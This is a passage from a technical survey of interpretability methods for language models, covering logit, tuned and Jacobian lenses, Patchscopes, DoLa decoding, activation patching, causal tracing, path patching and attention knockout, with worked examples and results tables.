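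Gurnee and colleagues' results on the Mars prompt match the objection's prediction. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onward, well before the logit lens showed even "Mars". In the first third of the layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_l$, which is the same for every input.

They propose the Jacobian lens, which uses a measured matrix in place of a trained one. Its entries are average derivatives, which describe how much a small change in coordinate $j$ of the state at layer $l$ changes coordinate $k$ of the final state, at the same position or a later one:

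$$(J_l)_{jk} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{i',k}^{L}}{\partial h_{i,j}^{l}}\right],\quad i' \ge i$$

The lens applies $J_l$ to the hidden state, then the usual normalisation and unembedding. A derivative taken on a single prompt would include whatever the later layers do with Mars in that context. Averaging the derivative over a thousand unrelated prompts is meant to leave only the general tendency of a Mars state to make the model output "Mars".

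Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step. The Jacobian lens found the step most reliably on all six, and the tuned lens did worse than the logit lens. On the multi-step questions, deleting the Jacobian lens's direction for the step changed the model's output about twice as much as deleting either other lens's direction. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, and the Jacobian lens was worst. The tuned lens is therefore better for measuring how early in the model one can predict the output, but poor for finding intermediate steps.

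*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses Stein's lemma to connect the Jacobian lens to the best linear readout. If hidden states had a Gaussian distribution, the lens's average derivative would be roughly the slope that a regression finds. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) objects that real hidden states are far from Gaussian, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

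The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens also varies by model. *Silent Dissent* (2026) searches the hidden states of AI agents that gave in to a majority for traces of their original premise. In one of its checks, the Jacobian lens did better than the logit lens on Qwen3.5-4B and a Llama model, no better on Qwen3.6-27B, and slightly worse on Gemma. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) counted the prompts where each lens found a word that the Italian model Minerva-7B left out of its output. In the upper-middle layers, the Jacobian lens found the word on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21.

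Control tasks are still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. As a control, the paper also trains probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The probes trained on the real labels scored higher than the controls by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1.

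A comparable control for lenses is to apply them to random vectors. Belrose and colleagues used both lenses to convert directions from the attention weights of a small Pythia model into lists of top words, then scored how similar the words in each list were. For one set of directions, the score rose from 0.116 with the logit lens to 0.167 with the tuned lens. For randomised weights, it rose from 0.070 to 0.116. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from the tuned lens itself, which produces more coherent word lists even from randomised weights.

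### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun and colleagues let the model itself put a hidden state into words. They run the model on a source prompt and record the state at one layer and position. They then run it on a second prompt, written to draw out a description, and replace the state of a placeholder token with the recorded one. The model completes the run and generates text. With $S$ for the source prompt, $T$ for the second prompt and $f$ for an optional map, the replacement is

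$$h_{i^*}^{l^*}(T) \leftarrow f\big(h_i^l(S)\big)$$

In one example, the source prompt is "Diana, Princess of Wales", and the state is recorded at its last word, "Wales". The second prompt lists a few names with short descriptions and ends with the placeholder "x". Given states from the first two layers, Vicuna 13B, a chat model from 2023, described a country in the United Kingdom. Given the state from layer 4, it described a title held by female sovereigns or queens consort, and given the one from layer 6, it described Diana. The logit lens rarely shows anything this clear in such early layers.

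The replacement step is the same as in activation patching, but activation patching usually uses an altered version of the first prompt as the second. The logit lens is also a special case, in which the state is inserted at the last layer without a mapping, so the model only normalises it and applies the unembedding. Using a trained affine map as $f$ instead gives the tuned lens.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues predicted the next token by inserting the state into a second prompt that repeats random words in pairs, which encourages the model to repeat whatever the state encodes. In four models from 2021 to 2023, this method did better than both the logit lens and the regression map from layer 10 upward. In the first ten layers, it did about as poorly as the logit lens.

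The model's remaining layers can add information, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose we insert the state from the last token of "Colosseum" at x in the prompt "The city where x stands is", and the model answers "Rome". The state may have encoded only the name of the landmark, and the model may have recalled the city after the insertion. The result shows that the state is enough for this model to produce "Rome" with this prompt, but not that the state already encoded the city. The worry about trained maps is therefore even greater here, because a large part of a language model takes the place of the map.

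Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using questions such as which currency a country uses. As a baseline, they gave the model the source text and the question, with no hidden states. Averaged over six kinds of fact, Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly this way and 38% with Patchscopes. Ministral 8B answered 68% and 27% correctly. Patchscopes scored lower even though an answer counted as correct if inserting the state at any layer produced it. Tests of this kind therefore cannot show that a Patchscope reveals anything beyond the input text. When the describing model had knowledge that the model under study lacked, the descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge.

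A wrong description is also hard to trace to its cause, which Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) note in *Lenses* may be the source model, the describing model or the prompt. They suggest inserting the state into several models, but this seems unlikely to help much across model families. Li and colleagues also tested a describer trained for the task. It named the right currency 79% of the time when both models were Llama, but a Ministral describer trained on Llama's states never did.

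### Tests across model families

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used both the logit lens and Patchscopes to check whether a model had settled on its answer at each of 8,864 steps of written reasoning, across three models and seven benchmarks. The two methods agreed on about 75% of steps, and in almost all the others only Patchscopes found the answer. The paper concludes that the logit lens is conservative, but the model may have worked out some of the extra answers only after Patchscopes inserted the hidden state into another prompt.

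The choice of lens matters more for some measurements than for others. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens in an exploratory check on yes/no questions, and its results changed little. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) computes a score called loudness from each lens to predict where one can decode a signal. With the logit lens, the score peaked at layer 13 in GPT-OSS-20B but was flat from layer 0 to layer 33 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it gave no information about depth in that model.

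The broadest test concerns DoLa, a decoding method from 2024 that uses the logit lens to make a model more factual. It assumes that factual knowledge enters the prediction in the later layers, so the tokens that gain most there should be the true ones. At each step, DoLa picks the earlier layer $P$ whose lens distribution differs most from the final one, and scores each token by its gain since that layer:

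$$F(t) = \log\frac{p^L(t)}{p^P(t)}$$

It excludes tokens with a low final probability, and a softmax turns the remaining scores into probabilities.

The original study reported results only for the first Llama models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models from seven families on two benchmarks. TruthfulQA questions invite common misconceptions, and in FACTOR the model must pick the correct continuation of a news text. The table gives the percentage correct with the best settings found for each model.

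| Model | TruthfulQA, plain | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, plain | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 26 | 32 | 58 | 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 | 29 | 72 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 | 25 | 67 | 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 | 37 | 69 | 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 | 34 | 83 | 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 35 | 85 | 86 |
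| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 | 82 | 82 |

Only the original Llama improved clearly on both. Part of its published gain was an artefact, because the original study scored answers without the final softmax, and this can favour an answer for its length. On a TruthfulQA measure that allows several correct answers, DoLa appeared to raise Llama 7B's score from 0.41 to 0.64 without the softmax, but the score reached only 0.52 with it.

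To find out why DoLa transfers poorly, Da Silva and colleagues used the logit lens to track the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers. Both started low and began to rise sharply at the same layer. Comparing the last layer with one before that rise therefore does little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

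## Activation patching: swapping hidden states between runs

The logit lens only reads hidden states. Activation patching replaces them, to test whether the output depends on them.

### Origins

The idea behind activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to separate the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied it to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They illustrate the method with a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects their health, so the drug has a direct effect on their health and an indirect effect through the aspirin. In a language model, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

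"Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis" studies how models choose between "he" and "she". After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, so "he" was about 0.14 times as likely as "she". After "The man said that", "he" was about 13 times as likely. To measure how much of this change passes through one neuron, the researchers kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt says "man". Researchers can run a model on both prompts and on any mixture of the two, but in a drug trial they can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug. In a related test on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, intervening on ten attention heads changed the output as much as intervening on all 144.

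In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) use the same kind of swap, which they call an interchange intervention, to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it starts by computing the sum of the first two at some location. We run it on (4, 5, 6), copy the activation at that location into a run on (1, 2, 3), and let that run finish. If we are right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. This test is demanding because the patched run has to produce the exact answer the algorithm predicts, for every pair of inputs.

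*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a third version, causal tracing, which corrupts the prompt with random noise instead of using a second prompt. Some researchers also use "causal tracing" for activation patching in general, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term.

### The procedure and a worked example

With "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt and "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted one, the procedure is:

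1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the stored clean one. The layers above then compute from the replacement.
4. Compare the output with those of the first two runs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every layer and position of interest.

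The two prompts need the same number of tokens, or their positions will not correspond. If the tokenizer splits "Louvre" into fewer tokens than "Colosseum", researchers have to choose another landmark. A sweep over 32 layers and seven positions takes 224 patched runs, so researchers often screen large models with faster gradient-based approximations. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) treats activation patching as the reference for judging these approximations.

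The usual measure of the output is the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Recovery is the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs that the patch closes:

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is +4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and +2.5 in the patched run. The patch moves the output by 4.5 of the 6 logits between the corrupted and clean runs, so the recovery is 0.75. A patch that moves the output away from the clean run has a negative recovery, and one that overshoots the clean run has a recovery above 1. The ratio is unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ. With a gap of 0.2 logits, for example, a shift of 0.1 would count as a recovery of 0.5.

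We could also calculate recovery from probabilities. If "Rome" and "Paris" were the only two tokens, the probability of "Rome" would be $1/(1+e^{-\mathrm{LD}})$:

| Run | Logit difference | Probability of "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 0.982 |
| Corrupted | −2 | 0.119 |
| Patched | 2.5 | 0.924 |
| Recovery | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The same patch scores higher on probability because probability levels off near 1. The last 1.5 logits, from 2.5 to 4, are a quarter of the logit gap but add less than 6 percentage points to the probability. If three components each contributed 2 logits, the first would raise the probability from 0.12 to 0.50, the second to 0.88, and the third only to 0.98. The same contribution would therefore add 38 points or 10, depending on how much the other components had already added.

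Parts of the heatmap are predictable. Patching "The" has no effect at any layer, because its state is the same in both runs. Patching "in" after the last layer always gives a recovery of 1, because the model computes its output from that state. The layers in between show where the information is. In the earlier hypothetical model, where a layer-20 head copies the city from "Colosseum" to "in", patching the landmark's last token would restore "Rome" up to layer 19, and patching "in" would restore it from layer 20 on. The heatmap would therefore clearly show the city moving between positions at layer 20, but would show much less clearly that the MLP writes it at layer 8.

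### What the corrupted prompt isolates

A patch has an effect only if the activation differs between the two runs. A component that prepares the model to name a city does the same thing for the Colosseum and the Louvre, so patching between those two prompts cannot reveal it. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest other contrasts for the same clean prompt. Using the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where the model represents the language, and using a pair of prompts ending in "the city of" and "the country of" shows where it determines which attribute to recall.

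*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* applies activation patching to counting letters. In the clean prompt, the model has to count the a's in "apple". One corrupted prompt changes the word to "ada", another changes the letter to "p", and a third changes both. Comparing the three heatmaps can separate components that track the word from components that track the letter.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much it matters which tokens are corrupted. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had traced this ability in GPT-2 small to attention heads that include three "name movers", which copy the right name to the output. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its patching effect was at least two standard deviations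 from the average over all heads. When they corrupted the second "John", every method they tried missed at least two of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, five of their six combinations of method and metric found all three. This corruption changes the names but not their positions, so it picks out the heads that handle the names.

### Denoising and noising

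The procedure above is called denoising. It puts clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether an activation is enough to restore the clean behaviour. Noising puts an activation from the Louvre run into the run on "The Colosseum is in" and measures how much of the clean behaviour is lost, which tests whether the model needs the original activation.

Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy model to show that denoising and noising can give different answers. The model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of two random words. Restoring only the head's output has no effect because the second word is still wrong, and restoring only the embedding of "Peace" has no effect because the first word is still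 wrong. Denoising therefore finds only the neuron. Noising finds the head, the embedding and the neuron, because corrupting any one of them breaks the completion. If the model instead had two components that could each produce the completion alone, denoising would find both and noising would find neither.

The example also shows why a high recovery does not mean that the patched component produced the result alone. Restoring the neuron was enough only because its stored value came from a run in which the head had already contributed. Zhang and Nanda's comparisons all use denoising, so they do not show how the same choices would affect noising results.

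### Causal tracing on GPT-2 XL

To find where a model recalls facts, Meng and colleagues took 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) completed correctly. In one example, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the answer is "Seattle".

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" corrupted each prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of all the tokens in the subject's name. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, and ten samples were drawn for each prompt. This lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. One hidden state at a time was then restored to its clean value.

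Restoring hidden states had strong effects in two regions. The late site was at the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, which is unsurprising because the model predicts the answer from there. The early site was at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring the state there after layer 15 (counting from 0) raised the probability of the answer by 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of the drop caused by the noise. The best layer differed between facts, and choosing it separately for each prompt brought the average probability to 19.5%.

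A hidden state contains the output of every layer below it, so these results do not show which sublayers were responsible. Meng and colleagues therefore also patched sublayer outputs. For an MLP, this replaces one term of the residual sum and leaves the rest corrupted:

$$h_i^l \leftarrow h_i^l(\text{corrupted}) - \mathrm{mlp}_i^l(\text{corrupted}) + \mathrm{mlp}_i^l(\text{clean})$$

Restoring a single sublayer generally had a negligible effect, so the experiments restored ten adjacent layers at once. At the last token of the subject, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more, with its largest effect in a window centred on layer 32.

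In a further test, they restored a hidden state at the subject but froze the MLP outputs at that position to their corrupted values. If the restored state contained only the subject's name, and the MLPs above it had to look up the fact, freezing them should remove the effect of restoring the state. It did so in the lowest layers. In higher layers, restoring the state worked almost as well with the MLPs frozen, which suggests that the state already contained what the model needed. Freezing attention instead produced no such difference between lower and higher layers.

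From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts when the model processes the last token of a subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They noted exceptions in which an earlier token of the subject was decisive, such as "Mitsubishi" for the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters and "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player. GPT-J (2021, 6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (2022, 20 billion parameters) had early and late sites similar to GPT-2's, but attention in their first layers mattered more.

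The pattern also appears in newer models. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), which studies questions with several correct answers, MLPs dominate at the subject in early layers, and the effect of attention at the last token peaks in the middle layers. Other studies have traced facts in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of always writing from left to right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same noise as Meng and colleagues to four models, some of them diffusion models, and finds an early MLP site and a late attention site in all four, although attention in early layers also contributes to a smaller degree in Qwen and Dream. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restored the MLPs of LLaDA-8B in groups of layers. Restoring only the early peak gave a score of 0.917, close to the 0.967 for all layers,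 while restoring only the late peak gave 0.207.

### Random noise or a matched token

Noise is convenient because it requires no second prompt, but a model never sees noisy embeddings in training. Zhang and Nanda compared it with replacing the key tokens with similar ones, such as Colosseum with Louvre. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they collected 145 pairs of prompts with equal token counts and different answers, and patched the MLPs at the subject's last token in windows of five layers. With noise, the patching effect peaked clearly around layer 16, as causal tracing would predict. With similar tokens, the peak was barely visible, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with similar tokens.

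Noise does not always produce a sharper result than matched tokens, so a fixed factor cannot correct for the difference. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, matched tokens gave a peak up to four times as strong as the peak from noise. On multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

One reason for the differences may be how each corruption affects the name movers. On normal prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads worked as before, except that the two names exchanged roles. When they added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other. The noise had therefore disturbed how the heads work as well as removing information, which made the damage harder to repair. Restoring the values of the heads that steer the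 name movers gave a recovery of 1.04 after the token swap and 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative.

In another task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a number above 45. The two corruption methods identified mostly different heads. The token-swap results largely matched what earlier studies had found with more elaborate methods, while the noise results were scattered over many heads.

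Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern with noise that matched the covariance of real embeddings and with uniform noise, but these checks do not address the comparison with natural prompts. The amount of noise also matters. Noise with the same standard deviation as the embeddings barely affected the model, so there was almost nothing to recover. Heimersheim and Nanda add that noise only slightly weaker than the original setting can still let the model find the right answer.

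Zhang and Nanda recommend matched tokens wherever possible, and noise only when no suitable replacement has the right number of tokens. Even with a natural corrupted prompt, the patched run can still be unnatural because it combines activations from two different texts. To check for this, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, compares each patched activation with the distribution of activations in normal runs. If the activation is far outside that distribution and the patch moves the output by at least a tenth of the original difference, the library marks the effect as possibly spurious.

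### Logit difference or probability

Using probability as the metric can change which tokens appear to matter. Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs at every position in GPT-2 XL and compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the total effect at its middle tokens. The table shows the first divided by the second.

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
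| Matched token | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When probability is used to measure the effect of patching, the last token stands out under both kinds of corruption. Its lead is small when the metric is logit difference, but under noise the middle tokens have a larger effect.

Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer. GPT-2 small has two attention heads, called "negative name movers", that lower the logit of the right name. After the token swap, the probability of that name averaged 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Patching one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, too little to count as a detection. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and they could detect neither head. They detected both using the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

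Dividing by a small probability can exaggerate the differences between layers. An earlier study of arithmetic used a metric that divides the change in the correct answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the study's very sharp peak with matched tokens, but traced it largely to that denominator, which was usually tiny.

The logit difference also cancels out effects that the two answers share. A component that raises the logits of all city names equally leaves "Rome" minus "Paris" unchanged. But a patch can raise the logit difference by breaking the model. In the worked example, the corrupted run favours "Paris" by 2 logits. A patch that destroyed all information about the landmark might bring the difference to 0, which would count as a recovery of 2/6, or 0.33, although the patch restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking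 the two logits separately. They trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree, but suggest calculating several, since this takes little compute compared with running the model.

One metric is the rank of the correct answer, which changes only when a patch moves the answer past another token, so it can miss a large contribution or attribute the whole effect to a small one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clean output also reflects changes unrelated to the task. For open-ended behaviour such as following instructions, it may be impossible to name a correct token, and Sun and colleagues argue that token-level measures are often too narrow.

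### Single layers or windows

Meng and colleagues patched windows of ten layers, which reveals effects too weak to see in single layers. But a peak at layer 17 then shows only that some combination of the layers around it matters. To see what windows add, Zhang and Nanda patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL one at a time and summed the effects over the layers in each window. If the layers acted independently, the sum should match the effect of patching them together. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original experiment, the joint peak was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Patching single layers produced only a weak peak, around layer 15.

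Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations. The layers in a window may jointly perform a step that none of them can do alone. Or a joint patch may stop corrupted information from re-entering, since a single restored layer passes its output to neighbours that are still processing the corrupted subject. They recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

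Corrupting the input with noise, measuring probability and patching windows of layers each made the early MLP site in GPT-2 XL look more concentrated than the alternative method did. The site probably exists, since *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also located it by disabling MLPs and with a gradient-based method. It is much less certain how sharply factual recall is confined to that site.

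### A recent example with stricter controls

In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) studied how models follow rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They wanted to know which layers encode whether the condition is true and which encode the answer word. Changing the number from 7 to 3 changes both, so to separate them they also used prompts with the rule reversed. They copied the hidden state at the last token of each prompt into a run where the rule is normal, the condition is true and the answer is "dog".

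| Source prompt | Condition | Its own answer | Patched output if the layer encodes the condition | Patched output if the layer encodes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rule | False | cat | cat | cat |
| Reversed rule | True | cat | dog | cat |
| Reversed rule | False | dog | cat | dog |

In Gemma-3-4B with English prompts, the effect of patching at layers 20 to 22 depended on the condition. States from the second kind of prompt almost never changed the answer to "cat", while those from the third did so at least 97% of the time. From layer 23 on, the pattern reversed. Patching at the number's position had its strongest effect at layers 14 and 15 and none by layer 20. The model therefore seems to evaluate the condition at the number and then move the result to the end of the prompt, much as it moves a landmark's city.

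A patch that breaks the model might leave "cat" slightly ahead of "dog" when neither is a likely output. To exclude such cases, Thavarasa and Sukumar counted an answer as changed only if the two words had a combined probability of at least 0.30. With this rule, inserting a random vector of the same length changed the answer only about 2% of the time. Inserting a state from an unrelated example, a control that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends, changed it about 4% of the time. Thavarasa and Sukumar also report recovery, using the formula above, but without the probability requirement, so a broken run could still receive partial credit.

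They analysed a model in a given language only if it answered at least 85% of the examples correctly, and they set their thresholds before running the main experiments. Of the 18 combinations of three models and six languages, 17 had a layer that met the criteria for encoding the condition separately from the answer. The exception was Qwen3-8B in Tamil, which scored 0.57 on a measure that required 0.60. A nearby layer would have passed, but they still counted this combination as a failure.

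A further control changed their conclusion. They trained a small subspace of the hidden state so that patching it would switch the answer between "dog" and "cat". This worked on all the held-out examples in all three models, which would normally suggest that they had found the mechanism that selects the answer. But patching the same subspace with "fox" and "owl" changed the answer at most 1.3% of the time. The subspace was specific to "dog" and "cat", which testing only those two words would not have shown. The study covers only a simple artificial task in models of up to 12 billion parameters, with a single run for each combination.

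## Following a path between components, and faster approximations

Patching an activation changes the input of every component that computes from it. In the earlier hypothetical model, replacing the layer-8 MLP's output at the last token of "Colosseum" with its output from the Louvre run would change the answer to "Paris". The answer therefore depends on that MLP, but the new vector reaches every later layer at that position and every later head that reads from that position. It might change what the layer-20 head copies to "in", or it might change where some other head attends. To tell these routes apart, we have to change only the input to a single later component.

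### Path patching

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching for this purpose. One chooses a sender, whose output will change, and a receiver, which is usually the query, key or value of a later attention head. To measure a component's direct effect on the logits, the receiver is the final hidden state. The procedure is a form of noising:

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and store the activations.
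2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's corrupted output, but hold every other attention head at its clean output.
3. Record what the receiver would compute in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded value, and let everything after it compute normally.
5. Measure the change in the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 closes every route that passes through a third head. The MLPs still recompute, so a "direct" path in this sense can pass through MLPs. If there are none on the way, the receiver's input is the clean residual sum with one term exchanged, where $s$ is the sender's output:

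$$x_R \leftarrow x_R(\text{clean}) - s(\text{clean}) + s(\text{corrupted})$$

In the Colosseum example, the sender would be the layer-8 MLP, and the receiver would be the value that the layer-20 head reads at the landmark. If patching this path changes the answer to "Paris", the MLP affects the answer through what the head copies. Patching the path into the head's key at the same position should make little difference, because the key affects only how much the head attends to that position, and the head would attend to either landmark.

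### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find a circuit, a set of components that together perform a task, in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The task was the name completion described earlier, with prompts like "When Mary and John went to the office, John gave a book to". The model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of examples, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The corrupted prompts had three unrelated names in place of the originals.

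They worked backwards from the output. Patching the direct paths from heads to the final state revealed the three name movers and two negative name movers mentioned earlier. To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", they patched paths into the name movers' queries and found four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John"). Patching paths into the values of those four heads revealed heads that detect the repeated name.

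| Head type | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | first "John" | records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | second "John" | first "John" | signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | gives the same signal, using the previous token heads' record |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | steers the name movers away from "John" |
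| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | copies the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of the name |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | varies | copies the name if the name movers are disabled |

A plain patch could have shown that the S-inhibition heads matter, but not that they work by changing the name movers' queries. To find out what these heads transmit, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. When the outputs carried the right positions but random names, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When the names were right but the positions of "Mary" and the first "John" were swapped, it fell to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name. The heads therefore mostly transmit where the repeated name is, and to a lesser extent which name it is.

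The circuit has 26 heads. With all other heads replaced by their average outputs on the three-name prompts, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. A harder test was to remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and check whether performance fell equally in both. It did for sets of heads chosen at random or by type. But a search for the worst case found sets where the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09 logits, almost the size of the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete. It also leaves the role of the MLPs largely unexplained. Removing most of them one at a time did little harm, but the model failed when all the MLPs after the first layer were removed together.

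The circuit did suggest a way to cause errors. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, repeating both names should make it fail more often. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4%. These results are for one small model from 2019. A first look at GPT-2 medium showed differences, because some of the heads that directly affected the output did not attend to the two names. Researchers have since used the same task to compare methods on models of up to 32 billion parameters, as described below.

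Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network of two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to its input. Writing the computation out in full gives the input a separate copy for each path:

$$G = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

In a normal run, all four copies of the input are the same. Setting $x_3$ to the corrupted input and leaving the others clean tests whether $f_1$ uses the output of $f_0$. The number of paths doubles with each added layer, so for large models one has to group them.

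"Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching" tests the standard explanation of induction heads, which continue a repeated text by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. The experiment used a two-layer model without MLPs, kept only the paths in that explanation, and corrupted all other paths into the induction heads. The explanation had the right heads but left out much of the information they use. It scored 28.2% on a scale where 0% is as bad as corrupting every path into these heads and 100% reproduces the model's loss on every token. Adding paths in which other first-layer heads pass on information about the current token, and making a few related changes, raised the score to 48.6%.

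### Attention knockout and the recall of facts

Attention knockout blocks a route between positions instead of changing the information it carries. In their 2023 study of factual recall, Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions at chosen layers and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. Since only attention moves information between positions, a large fall means that the answer depended on information from those positions at those layers.

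They blocked attention by setting the scores of the chosen positions to minus infinity before the softmax. The remaining weights then still sum to one, so they all grow by the same factor. With $B$ for the set of blocked positions, the new weights are

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - \sum_{k \in B} a_{ik}}, \qquad j \notin B$$

Setting the blocked weights to zero after the softmax instead leaves the other weights unchanged, so the total falls below one. Suppose a head at "in" puts weights of 0.6 on "Colosseum", 0.3 on "is" and 0.1 on "in". Blocking "Colosseum" before the softmax changes the other two to 0.75 and 0.25, while blocking it afterwards leaves them at 0.3 and 0.1. Blocking before the softmax therefore makes the head copy 2.5 times as much as usual from the remaining positions, which could itself harm the prediction. Blocking afterwards only removes one term from the head's output,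 as does replacing the value vector at "Colosseum" with zeros. Researchers who use knockout should therefore report which version they used.

Blocking attention in a single layer is often not enough, because the information may already have moved in an earlier one. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked windows of nine layers in the largest GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", blocking attention to the subject in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which specify the relation, in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation first and information about the subject later.

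Combining knockout with other experiments, they proposed that these models recall a fact in three steps:

1. Early MLPs enrich the state at the subject's last token with many facts about the subject.
2. Attention moves information about the relation to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract the right answer from the subject's state.

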